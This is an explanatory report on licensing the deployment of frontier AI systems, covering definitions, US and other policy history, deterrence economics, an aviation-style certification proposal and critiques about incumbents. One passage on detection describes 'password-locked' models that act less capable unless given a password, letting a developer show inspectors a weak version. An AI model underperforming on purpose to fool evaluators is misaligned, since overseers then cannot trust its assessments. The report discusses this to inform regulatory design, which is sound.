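# Licensing the Deployment of Powerful AI Systems: Incentives, Enforcement and Open Models

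## What an AI licence is and what it could cover

A deployment licence for artificial intelligence is a revocable government permission that a company must hold before it releases a powerful AI system or offers it to others. The idea reached mainstream American politics in 2023, when the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the Senate for such licensing. Banks, airlines, nuclear power stations and pubs already need similar permissions. Supporters expect a company to limit its own promotion, sales or use of AI for fear of losing a valuable licence, which this report calls licence-based restraint. Critics reply that licences protect established firms, leave too much to officials' discretion, or fail because people can copy and alter software. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a government would license, and proposals differ on this even when they use the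 same terms.

### What makes a permission a licence

Most regulation lets a company act first and penalises it later if it broke a rule. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, contrasted this with a licence, which a developer would need before releasing a model widely and would keep only while it could show that it met set safety standards. The authority that granted the licence could revoke it, as bank supervisors in the European Union can already do with banking licences. The white paper had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the industry was involved in the idea early.

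In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) describes a licence as primarily an act of exclusion, since nobody without one may do the licensed activity, and secondarily a set of duties. Exclusion also gives a licence its monetary value. If only a few firms may sell, each can expect extra profit, and the licence value is what that future extra profit is worth today, which a firm loses if its licence is revoked.

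Several other instruments resemble a licence. One is registration, in which a company tells the government who it is and what it is doing but need not wait for approval. In practice, registration can be hard to distinguish from licensing. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must not only register but also go through security risk assessments and accept inspections.

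Certification confirms that a product or company meets a standard, and it can be voluntary. The former FCC chairman gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the agency's technical criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC also issues more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Unlike a broadcaster's licence, which keeps others off its frequency, the toy's certificate gave its maker no exclusive right.

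Licensing most closely resembles approval regulation. A medicines regulator requires tests, examines the results and decides, product by product, whether a company may sell. A deployment licence could work the same way, and Anderljung and colleagues make this comparison. But a licence can also depend on how its holder behaves after release, including how it guards its systems, reports accidents or supervises customers. A regulator could then revoke the licence for misconduct even if the product had passed every test.

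A stop order halts a system that needed no prior permission. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models it had just released. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome an arbitrary licensing regime. But Anthropic had not needed permission to release the models, so it had no permission to lose. It and its competitors could fear another order, which is a vaguer threat than losing a specific licence with known conditions.

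The copyright licence attached to downloaded software is a different kind of licence, because no public authority grants it or can revoke it. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, want developers to write limits on use into these licences, and they specify that they mean a contract, not a permit. The software's owner has to detect a violation and then go to court or arbitration, for breach of contract or for infringement.

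### Weights, access and copies

Licensing proposals usually target frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Anderljung and colleagues count a model as frontier only if it could also have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them until the model can write software or pass an exam. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

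A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a chatbot or an API, which lets other companies' software connect to the model. The developer can then monitor use, refuse some requests and cut off one customer or all of them. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. If a regulator later revokes the developer's licence, the downloaded copies will still work.

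Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It costs far less than training from scratch, and many companies offer it to customers as a service. It can also give a model abilities that nobody examined when the regulator approved the original. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another so that it gains similar abilities, and it doesn't require access to the other model's weights.

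In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. In March, a group at Stanford University tried to recreate ChatGPT for under $600 by fine-tuning LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model. The group soon took the resulting model, Alpaca, offline over cost and safety concerns, but the code for repeating the work stayed public. Anderljung and colleagues note that later research found such copies fell short of the larger model. Even so, a licensing authority would have faced a leaked model and a cheap derivative within weeks. Both would have been part of the regime's unlicensed supply, meaning the products and models available outside it because they are illegal, foreign or exempt.

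### From the data centre to the user

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) argues that a government could license any of the three stages of making a frontier model, which are acquiring hardware, training and deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft, which supplied the computing hardware for ChatGPT, would need a licence approving its high-performance data centres as places to train models. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a frontier model in one of those centres, then for another licence to offer the finished model to customers.

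Smith also describes a single licence that a developer would obtain before starting and would have to keep in good standing throughout. In another variant, the only licence is for deployment, but the regulator refuses it unless the developer can show that it also trained the model safely and securely. This covers training without a second licence, but a developer that never applies to deploy its model never has to show how it was trained.

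Anderljung and colleagues see a reason to consider licensing development as well, because a deployment licence would not cover a model before its release. Someone could steal the model during that time. Developers also test models with outside workers and use them internally, and they may never sell some models because they would rather sell what those models produce. Internal use can matter a great deal even though the model is legally unreleased. As a precedent, they cite experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, even as a test.

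Campaigners have drawn the lines differently. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from an advocacy group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, has three tiers:

- A training licence for developers whose model will take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and totals of this kind are the usual rough measure of a model's scale. Applicants would submit plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.
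- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ such operations per second. Holders would track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An application licence for developers who build on a licensed model. The regulator would approve automatically any application that did not significantly raise the model's capabilities.

A data centre running at full capacity at the compute licence's threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach the model licence's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many facilities too small to train a licensable model in a commercially sensible time, presumably to stop developers from avoiding the rules by spreading one training run over several facilities.

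The scheme has no separate tier for a developer's release of its own model, so the training licence and the regulator's general powers have to cover such releases. If a developer broke the prohibitions on dangerous capabilities, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its systems and pursue it criminally, and a safety board could order the shutdown of any model or application. In a version for the United States, ControlAI would also require applicants for the application licence to declare their product's purpose and economic sector. This is meant to stop a company from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for one harmless use of it.

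Licensing users is the least developed option. Other fields do it. Amateur radio operators hold FCC licences, and the pathogen programme places duties on the people who possess or handle the material. For AI, the nearest proposals are ControlAI's checks on data-centre customers and schemes that give "trusted partners" early access to a model. It would be absurd to license every ordinary chatbot user, since there are more than a billion of them, but less so to license the use of a particular dangerous capability.

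### Licensing a company or licensing a model

Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that a government could license "either the activity or the entity", but they don't discuss the choice further. It deserves more discussion because it determines what a company stands to lose.

A company licence works like a banking licence. The authority assesses the firm's management, security and testing procedures, then permits it to carry on a line of business. The firm needs no new permission for new models or routine updates as long as it meets the licence conditions. Revocation closes the whole business, so the licence is very valuable to the firm, and revoking it would do a lot of damage. A model licence works more like a drug approval. Each new system needs its own decision, and revocation removes one product while the company continues to sell the others. The smaller loss makes the penalty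 easier for a regulator to impose and for the company to bear.

Under model licensing, someone also has to decide how much a model can be fine-tuned before it needs a new application, a question drug regulators rarely face. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for modifications without significant capability gains, but this depends on a reliable way to measure those gains. A government could require both licences, as Smith's example does in part, with one for the data centre's owner and another for the finished model.

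### From alehouses to the Senate

Governments have long used licences to control a seller's customers. In 1552 the English Parliament required a licence to keep an alehouse, citing the "abuses and disorders" common in such places. Keepers had a duty to prevent disorder among their drinkers. AI proposals often similarly make the developer answerable for some of what its users do.

The modern proposal took shape at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, and the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains most of the positions that people still hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his first reform would be a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. He also wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, which amounts to adding approval regulation. He had in mind the far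 more powerful systems he expected later, and did not think the models of the day needed a licence. In his written testimony, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*, he asked more loosely for "licensing or registration requirements", which suggests that either might be enough.

Senator Lindsey Graham argued that licensing would give companies a reason to behave, because they could be "taken out of business". He compared it to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a licence from a commission. Losing a licence would close a company only if the licence covered the whole company or its only valuable model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, preferred a safety review before a product reaches 100 million people, like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, and an agency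 able to recall the product. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency. She thought that some tools might "potentially" need a licence, but wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology. Senator Mazie Hirono said that she could not picture a licensing scheme for anything so vast.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the hearing, announced a framework for legislation on 8 September 2023. Its first heading calls for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, but the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal is less definite. It would require companies to "register" if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licences would depend on the company maintaining programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The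 body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff would guard against regulatory capture, in which firms steer their regulator for their own benefit. This is mostly a company licence, with information about models attached, and the licensing passage has no provision for revocation. The two senators proposed a more direct restriction in September 2025. Their new bill would bar the deployment of an advanced model until it met required safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

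As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires permission to release an AI system, though Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a bill that would go further and require permission for advanced AI development. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary early access for the government and specified that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. That disclaimer did not limit the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later, and by October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described American practice as de facto licensing under an unpublished framework. The European Union's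 AI Act, in its 2024 text, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require a licence before release. Its transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the Union has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. China appears to come closest to requiring permission. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of services offered to the public that can sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms, which fits the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026).

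## The case for licensing: a permit worth keeping restrains its holder

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to a handful of firms that run critical infrastructure, and committed $100 million to helping them secure their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues for licensing on the grounds that Anthropic alone made the decision to limit access. No regulator could have required it, and no government could have stopped a less careful company from releasing a similar model to everyone. The article proposes that governments license training runs above a set amount of computing, and that a regulator be able to test each finished model and keep it off the market.

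Most supporters of licensing argue that an unlicensed company might release something dangerous. Another argument is that the risk of losing a valuable licence restrains the company that holds it. Most politicians have taken this argument little further than Senator Graham's remark in 2023 that companies could be "taken out of business", although economists worked out the logic in the 1970s.

### Who has asked for licences

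Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. A model can have dangerous abilities its developer didn't expect, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and copies spread fast. But they thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where other rules looked inadequate, and that it might have been excessive for the models of 2023. One of their examples of a sufficiently dangerous ability was an unprecedented capacity for cyberattack. Mythos Preview comes close to that description, so their condition is much less hypothetical now.

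Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, made a national-security case for licensing to the Senate in April 2023. In testimony that Anderljung and colleagues quote, he asked for a licensing regime that would stop companies from freely sharing the most capable models with the world, including America's competitors. Developers would also have to give "certain guarantees of security" before deployment. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, backed licences the same year, both for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Either man may have changed his view since.

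Altman has changed his position at least once. Two years after he asked senators for a licensing agency, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. By September 2026 he agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for slower progress, though that did not amount to asking for licences again.

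Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has been more consistent. In 2023 he wanted governments to set red lines that AI systems must not cross, and his warning to developers was very close to the economists' argument: "If you violate the red lines, your company is at risk" (Fortune, 2023). He still held this view in a September 2026 interview, NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He compared merely slowing down to driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that a developer could pass only by demonstrating that its system was safe, as the makers of aircraft and medicines must.

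Russell also argues for licensing on competitive grounds. He told Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop. Each company fears losing ground if it alone is careful. A license that they all need removes much of that fear, at least among companies under the same government. In the same conversation, Russell said that the White House had quietly begun discussing an FDA-like regime with the main developers. Lawfare, which thinks the administration came close to overreacting, reports that some officials floated strict licensing before deployment and that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went especially far.

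In October 2026 Common Dreams published a call for Congress to make any public share offering by a frontier developer conditional on a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms, and a public power, which no supply contract could override, to pause training or deployment. The argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The law grants this privilege on the premise that firms can insure against or compensate for the harm they do. Nobody can compensate for the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly described, so the article concludes that control has to come beforehand. It notes that Congress has required approval for securities issued by railways and electric utilities, and that it opened nuclear power to private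 industry in 1954 only under federal licence. Anthropic was then preparing an offering that could become the largest ever, and the article called for postponing it until Congress had passed such a law.

OpenAI's former safety lead also asked for something similar, wanting frontier releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", according to *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026).

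### How much a licence can deter

Suppose a company holds a licence whose extra profit is worth V today. It is considering a breach of the licence conditions that would gain it an amount G, perhaps by skipping an expensive test or by selling to a customer it ought to refuse. With probability q, the regulator will discover the breach and revoke the licence. A company that complies keeps V. A company that breaches has G, plus a chance of (1 − q) of still holding V. Complying pays better when

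V > G + (1 − q) × V, which simplifies to G < q × V.

The probability q is the chance that the regulator detects the breach multiplied by the chance that it then revokes the licence.

Suppose a licence brings in $10 billion of extra profit a year, indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, its present value V is $10 billion divided by 0.10, or $100 billion. If the regulator detects half of all breaches and revokes the licence in 40% of those cases, q is 20%. The licence then deters any breach worth less than 20% of $100 billion, or $20 billion.

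The limit is the same for a company that could cheat every year. If cheating brought in an extra $20 billion a year but carried a 20% risk each year of losing the licence, the company's expected profits would be worth $100 billion, the same as an honest company's.

Suppose the permit covers one model with a single year of sales left. V falls to about $9.1 billion, and at the same q the permit deters only breaches worth up to about $1.8 billion. The regulator is as vigilant and strict as before, but the company has less to lose. The other rows below change one assumption at a time. All figures are illustrative.

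| Case | Licence value | Chance of detection | Chance of revocation after detection | Largest breach deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company licence, base example | $100 billion | 50% | 40% | $20 billion |
| Company discounts future profit at 25% | $40 billion | 50% | 40% | $8 billion |
| Breach in full public view | $100 billion | 100% | 40% | $40 billion |
| Well-hidden breach | $100 billion | 5% | 40% | $2 billion |
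| Permit for one model, one year of sales left | $9.1 billion | 50% | 40% | $1.8 billion |

A company whose managers expect the market to be unrecognisable in a few years will behave roughly as if it had a discount rate as high as 25%, so it has little reason to sacrifice profit now to keep its licence until 2035.

To deter a breach worth $20 billion to the company with a fine, at the same 50% chance of detection, a regulator would have to charge $40 billion and be certain of collecting it. With a licence, the regulator only has to stop the company from earning money in future. It is uncertain whether a government would do that to a major AI developer, and the 40% assumed in the example may be generous.

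A V of $100 billion is plausible. In October 2026 Common Dreams cited a valuation of Anthropic near $2 trillion. The licence is worth less than the company, because a developer that lost its American licence might still sell abroad, rent out its computing capacity or sell the business to a licence holder. But if revocation destroyed even a tenth of a $2 trillion company's value, V would be $200 billion.

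Long-term contracts complicate this. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If a company in that position lost its licence, it would still owe more than $400 billion, so unless it could resell the capacity, it would lose more than its profit. This strengthens the threat of revocation, but it also makes ignoring a safety problem more tempting, because the company would still have to pay for computing during a pause that stopped its revenue. For this reason, Common Dreams called for licences to be in place before the company had public shareholders to satisfy.

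### The economics behind the argument

University of Chicago economists Gary Becker and George Stigler set out the core of this reasoning in their discussion of corrupt officials in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). A police officer who earns no more than he could elsewhere loses little if he is dismissed for taking a bribe. If the police pay him more than the outside wage, dismissal costs him all the extra pay he would have received. The extra pay has to be larger when the bribes on offer are larger or when detection is less likely. This follows from rearranging the inequality above, which shows that the value of the job, V, must exceed G divided by q.

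Well-paid jobs of this kind attract too many applicants. Becker and Stigler therefore suggested that recruits pay an entrance fee, which honest officers would recover through higher salaries and a pension. An AI regulator could similarly require each developer to post a large bond, which the developer would forfeit if it lost its licence. The developer would then have something to lose even if the regulator licensed every qualified applicant, so the incentive would not depend entirely on keeping competitors out. The leading licensing proposals rarely include anything like this bond, though the compensation funds in the October 2026 proposal come close.

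Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler applied similar reasoning to ordinary firms in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They asked how a seller can credibly promise quality when buyers can't check it before paying and no court will enforce the promise. They argued that customers stop buying from a seller who cheats. The threat of losing them deters cheating only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profit from repeat business exceeds what the seller would save by cheating once.

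Big AI developers already face this pressure from customers, which gives them a reason to make their products reliable but much less reason to protect outsiders. A customer who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers has no complaint about the product and will probably keep paying for it. A licence lets a regulator, who can act for the hospital, end the company's profits. This works only if the licence is profitable. Unless the holder has posted a bond, that profit comes from restricting who may compete, which is the first thing critics of licensing object to.

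### Needing the next approval

In the example above, a permit for one ageing model deters very little, which suggests that approving models one at a time is a weak way to discipline a company. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell reply in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, partly because patents run out. Even a company with a profitable drug on the market therefore needs the regulator's approval for the next one, and has reason to avoid a reputation for falsifying trials or concealing side effects.

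*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation of frontier models, applies this argument to AI. If anything, the argument fits AI better than drugs, because a company that needs several approvals a year is almost always waiting for one. *Certified Safe* put the interval between a developer's model generations at one to two years, but developers now release models much faster. Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches as inherent to staying at the frontier.

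In the model, repeat approval adds the value of future products to V. Misconduct over an AI model with one year left could then put at risk most of the $100 billion that the whole business is worth. The regulator could also use a milder penalty, such as a delay. A three-month delay to a product line earning $10 billion a year costs $2.5 billion. If the regulator detected half of all breaches and imposed this delay each time, the expected loss would be $1.25 billion. That is not far below the $1.8 billion deterred by the threat of revoking the old permit, and nobody would have to switch off a product that people were using.

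Two of the cases in *Certified Safe* count against this argument, though. Volkswagen installed "defeat devices" in 11 million vehicles so that their diesel engines would produce lower emissions in the laboratory than on the road. Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was certifying the 737 MAX. Both companies deceived their regulators even though they had to go back to them with every new model. Perhaps they thought they were unlikely to be caught, or doubted that any regulator would seriously obstruct such a large manufacturer. Volkswagen hid the devices until August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told the regulators about them.

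### How a model would earn its certificate

*Certified Safe* takes most of its procedure from type certification, the FAA's process for approving new aircraft designs. Its imaginary regulator is a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. The process would cover models that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the threshold for ControlAI's training licence, and more than any model had used when the proposal appeared. The process has five phases, and the company can't move on from one until the regulator agrees.

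In the first phase, ideation, the company consults the agency informally about what it wants to build and reports how much computing it expects to use. This phase mostly serves to filter out projects well below the threshold, unless their design is novel enough to deserve attention anyway.

Before training a model, the company must apply for authorisation. It describes the model's architecture and training data, gives a timetable, and explains its safety measures and the security of every site that will hold the weights. It must also predict how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the application. The company has an incentive to predict accurately, because it must pay for unnecessary precautions if it overstates the model's abilities and may have to stop training partway through if it understates them.

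During training, which takes several months, the company tests saved copies of the unfinished model against its predictions. If the results fall outside the agreed range, it has to revise its forecasts and perhaps tighten security. The board can halt the run in extreme cases, such as when the model already matches the world's best models a third of the way through. Meanwhile, the company and the board write down the requirements the finished model must meet, called the certification basis, and the experiments that will show it meets them.

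Aviation requirements can be listed precisely. For example, a two-engined airliner that has climbed past 400 feet after take-off must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and the FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. Nobody could write a comparable list for AI in 2024, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges. It classes both choosing the requirements and proving that a model meets them as "deep" problems, its category for the most serious threats to the scheme.

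The fourth phase is called "compliance showing and finding", a term from aviation. The company runs the agreed experiments and tries to draw out the model's worst behaviour. Where no single test can settle a requirement, it submits a structured argument based on several kinds of evidence. The agency has complete access to the model, so it can repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which ones, and add private tests of its own. If the model falls short, the company can offer more evidence, change the model, or ask to release it in a more limited way. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so *Certified Safe* expects companies to prefer a more limited release, in which case licensing would restrain them before they had a licence.

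Approval comes with two documents. A deployment card sets out the conditions under which the company may offer the model, and any other deployment is illegal. A set of instructions explains what the company must do to keep the model safe. The fifth phase then lasts as long as the model is in use. The company and the agency periodically retest it with the latest techniques, the company reports incidents, and inspectors visit. The agency can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate. Certificates don't need regular renewal, so once a model is on sale, the agency's power depends on inspections and on the company's need for another approval.

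As evidence that such a system works, *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia on two 737 MAX aircraft, a design the FAA had certified. The FAA's record is still very good, but counting only deaths on American airlines overstates how well it approves aircraft.

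### What the theory predicts a licence holder will do

Advertising should be the easiest conduct to restrain. A company can't advertise in secret, so the regulator is close to 100% likely to detect a forbidden advertisement. In the base example, this doubles the largest breach deterred to $40 billion, far more than any advertising campaign could earn. The theory therefore predicts that licence holders will stop making claims and targeting audiences that the conditions prohibit, and will probably avoid borderline advertising where the rules are vague. It doesn't predict less advertising overall. Klein and Leffler argued that heavy spending on a brand can reassure buyers, because the company would lose its investment if it cheated. A licensed developer might well spend more on advertising that presents it as responsible.

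A valuable licence should also make a developer screen its customers much more strictly. Suppose a customer has a one in a thousand chance of committing a serious abuse for which the developer could lose its licence. If V is $100 billion and q is 20%, serving that customer has an expected cost of $20 million. A developer that cared only about profit would turn the customer away unless the account was worth more than that. With the one-year permit, the expected cost would be about $1.8 million.

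Anderljung and colleagues propose measures of this kind for models that have both dangerous and harmless uses, including identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on certain applications and close monitoring after release. Regulators could write these into a licence, but a developer with enough to lose might adopt them without being ordered to. It might also refuse legitimate customers. A small biology laboratory with a good reason to ask about pathogens, for example, brings in little revenue and is expensive to vet. The developer stands to lose from any abuse and gets only a small part of the benefit of the laboratory's research, so refusing is the safe choice. A regulator that wants useful research to continue would have to protect such customers in the licence conditions.

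Licence holders are also likely to report companies that sell similar models without a licence, because those companies take their customers and so reduce the value of their licences. Established developers have the expertise to recognise such models. They have less incentive to report another licence holder. The reporter may pick up some of its rival's customers, but in an industry with a handful of firms, the rival probably knows something embarrassing about the reporter and could reveal it in return. A scandal at one company can also bring stricter conditions for all of them. Licence holders will therefore probably report unlicensed sellers much more often than they report each other. In any case, rivals can test only the products that a company offers to the public, and they know little about what happens inside it.

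All these predictions depend on what the regulator can detect. *Certified Safe* describes research in which developers "password-locked" a model, making it imitate a less capable one unless the user entered the password. A company could in principle show inspectors the weak version and use the strong one. The proposal lists unauthorised deployment, including secret use inside the company, as a deep problem. It recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, since employees can see things that inspectors can't. US securities regulators awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million in 2021. If such a scheme raised the chance of detecting a well-hidden breach from 5% to 25%, the licence in the base example would deter breaches worth up to $10 billion instead of $2 billion.

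Fear of losing a licence doesn't deter a developer from taking risks it hasn't noticed. If a developer doesn't know that its model can design a pathogen, a more valuable licence can at most persuade it to look harder. This is the best reason to combine a revocable licence with compulsory testing. Tests may find dangers the developer missed, and the threat of revocation discourages it from hiding those it knows about.

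The regulator must also be willing to punish the conduct, so the licence has to prohibit it. If the licence conditions cover only cyberattacks and biological weapons, a developer could design its chatbot to keep lonely teenagers talking until three in the morning without risking any of its $100 billion, even if the regulator knew.

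## The case against: licences protect incumbents

A licence restrains a company only if losing it would hurt, and critics say the loss would hurt mainly because the licence keeps competitors out. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made a related criticism on 30 November 2026, after Amodei published an outline for federal legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" and described its requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He wrote that the requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

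*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on the speed of development, and government power to block training or a release. This isn't strictly a licensing scheme, but a developer would bear many of the same costs as under a licence, so Sacks's objection applies to licensing too.

But his objection is about compliance costs, which could keep small firms out even if the regulator were fair. Capture usually means that licence holders influence the rules, which is a different problem. Critics also worry that even with cheap compliance and an honest regulator, a country might end up relying on a few companies whose models share the same faults.

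### What compliance costs a small developer

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) warns that heavy requirements before and after release may be too expensive for smaller developers and could amount to a partial ban. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) objects particularly to licences for development, under which a newcomer would need permission even to try to build a model as good as the incumbents'.

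Economists have mostly studied this effect in occupations. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2019), compared occupations that some states license more widely than others. They estimated that licensing raised wages but cut employment by more than a quarter, and that workers and consumers together lost about 12% of the value the occupation had created for them. In another study, Kleiner and colleagues used insurance claims to study the effects of state changes to how independently nurse practitioners could work. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

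Licensing worked better for midwives. American states and cities began to license them at different times between 1900 and 1940, and D. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that the requirement reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Guha and colleagues report that, across the wider literature, quality improved when governments first regulated some health occupations, but ever stricter requirements brought diminishing returns. AI today is closer to midwifery in 1900 than to nursing now, which favours a basic licence over an elaborate one. The comparison is loose, though, because these occupations had thousands of practitioners and frontier AI has a handful of companies.

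Medicines are closer in scale. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $985 million, based on 63 of the 355 that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. That figure covers all research and development, although critics of licensing sometimes treat it as the cost of approval. The FDA's application fee is a little over $4 million. The cost of regulation lies between the two, because companies would run some of their clinical trials even if nobody required them.

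In 1962, Congress began requiring proof that drugs worked, and the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. In 1973, Sam Peltzman tried to isolate the law's effect and attributed most of the fall to it. Later researchers pointed out that the number of new drugs fell in other countries too.

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) is more useful for AI because it examines which companies face the delay. The first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about seven months (34%) longer than those that followed, and small firms were less likely to go first. Waits shortened once the regulator had published clear guidelines. In frontier AI, the leaders would usually go first, so they would face much of the delay while the regulator learned to assess new systems. A start-up with an unusual design would not benefit from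 following them, and it could run out of money during a seven-month delay.

These costs can be compared with a rough estimate of the cost of training. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the approximate scale of the leading models according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), costs 100 times as much, or about $1.4 billion. Neither figure includes researchers' pay or failed experiments.

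A compliance team of 25 specialists at $400,000 each would cost $10 million a year. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, which opposes Amodei's proposals, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluation, or $200 million a year. A smaller company would presumably need less.

| Yearly compliance cost | Compared with a 10²⁵ FLOP run ($14 million) | Compared with a 10²⁷ FLOP run ($1.4 billion) | Compared with $500 million of revenue |
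|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 71% | 0.7% | 2% |
| $200 million | 14 times the cost of the run | 14% | 40% |

Sacks is therefore right about any rule that applies to every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP. The cheaper programme adds little to a frontier developer's costs, but it adds 71% to the cost of the smallest run the rule would cover.

### Exempting small companies

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. When Sacks made a similar accusation in October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic (2026) later proposed such thresholds in its Advanced AI Framework, which would cover a developer only if its models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and it either earned more than $500 million a year from AI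 or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A House discussion draft from the same month has two tiers, starting at $50 million and $500 million in revenue, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

With Anthropic's thresholds, a $10 million programme would cost a covered company at most 2% of its AI revenue or 1% of its research budget. That answers most of the complaint about start-ups for now. Sacks replied, in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that the bill Anthropic drafted from these ideas would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point that coverage could widen over time. The framework adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation, but AI companies' revenues have grown far faster than prices. An agency would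 review the criteria every year and could choose to raise them.

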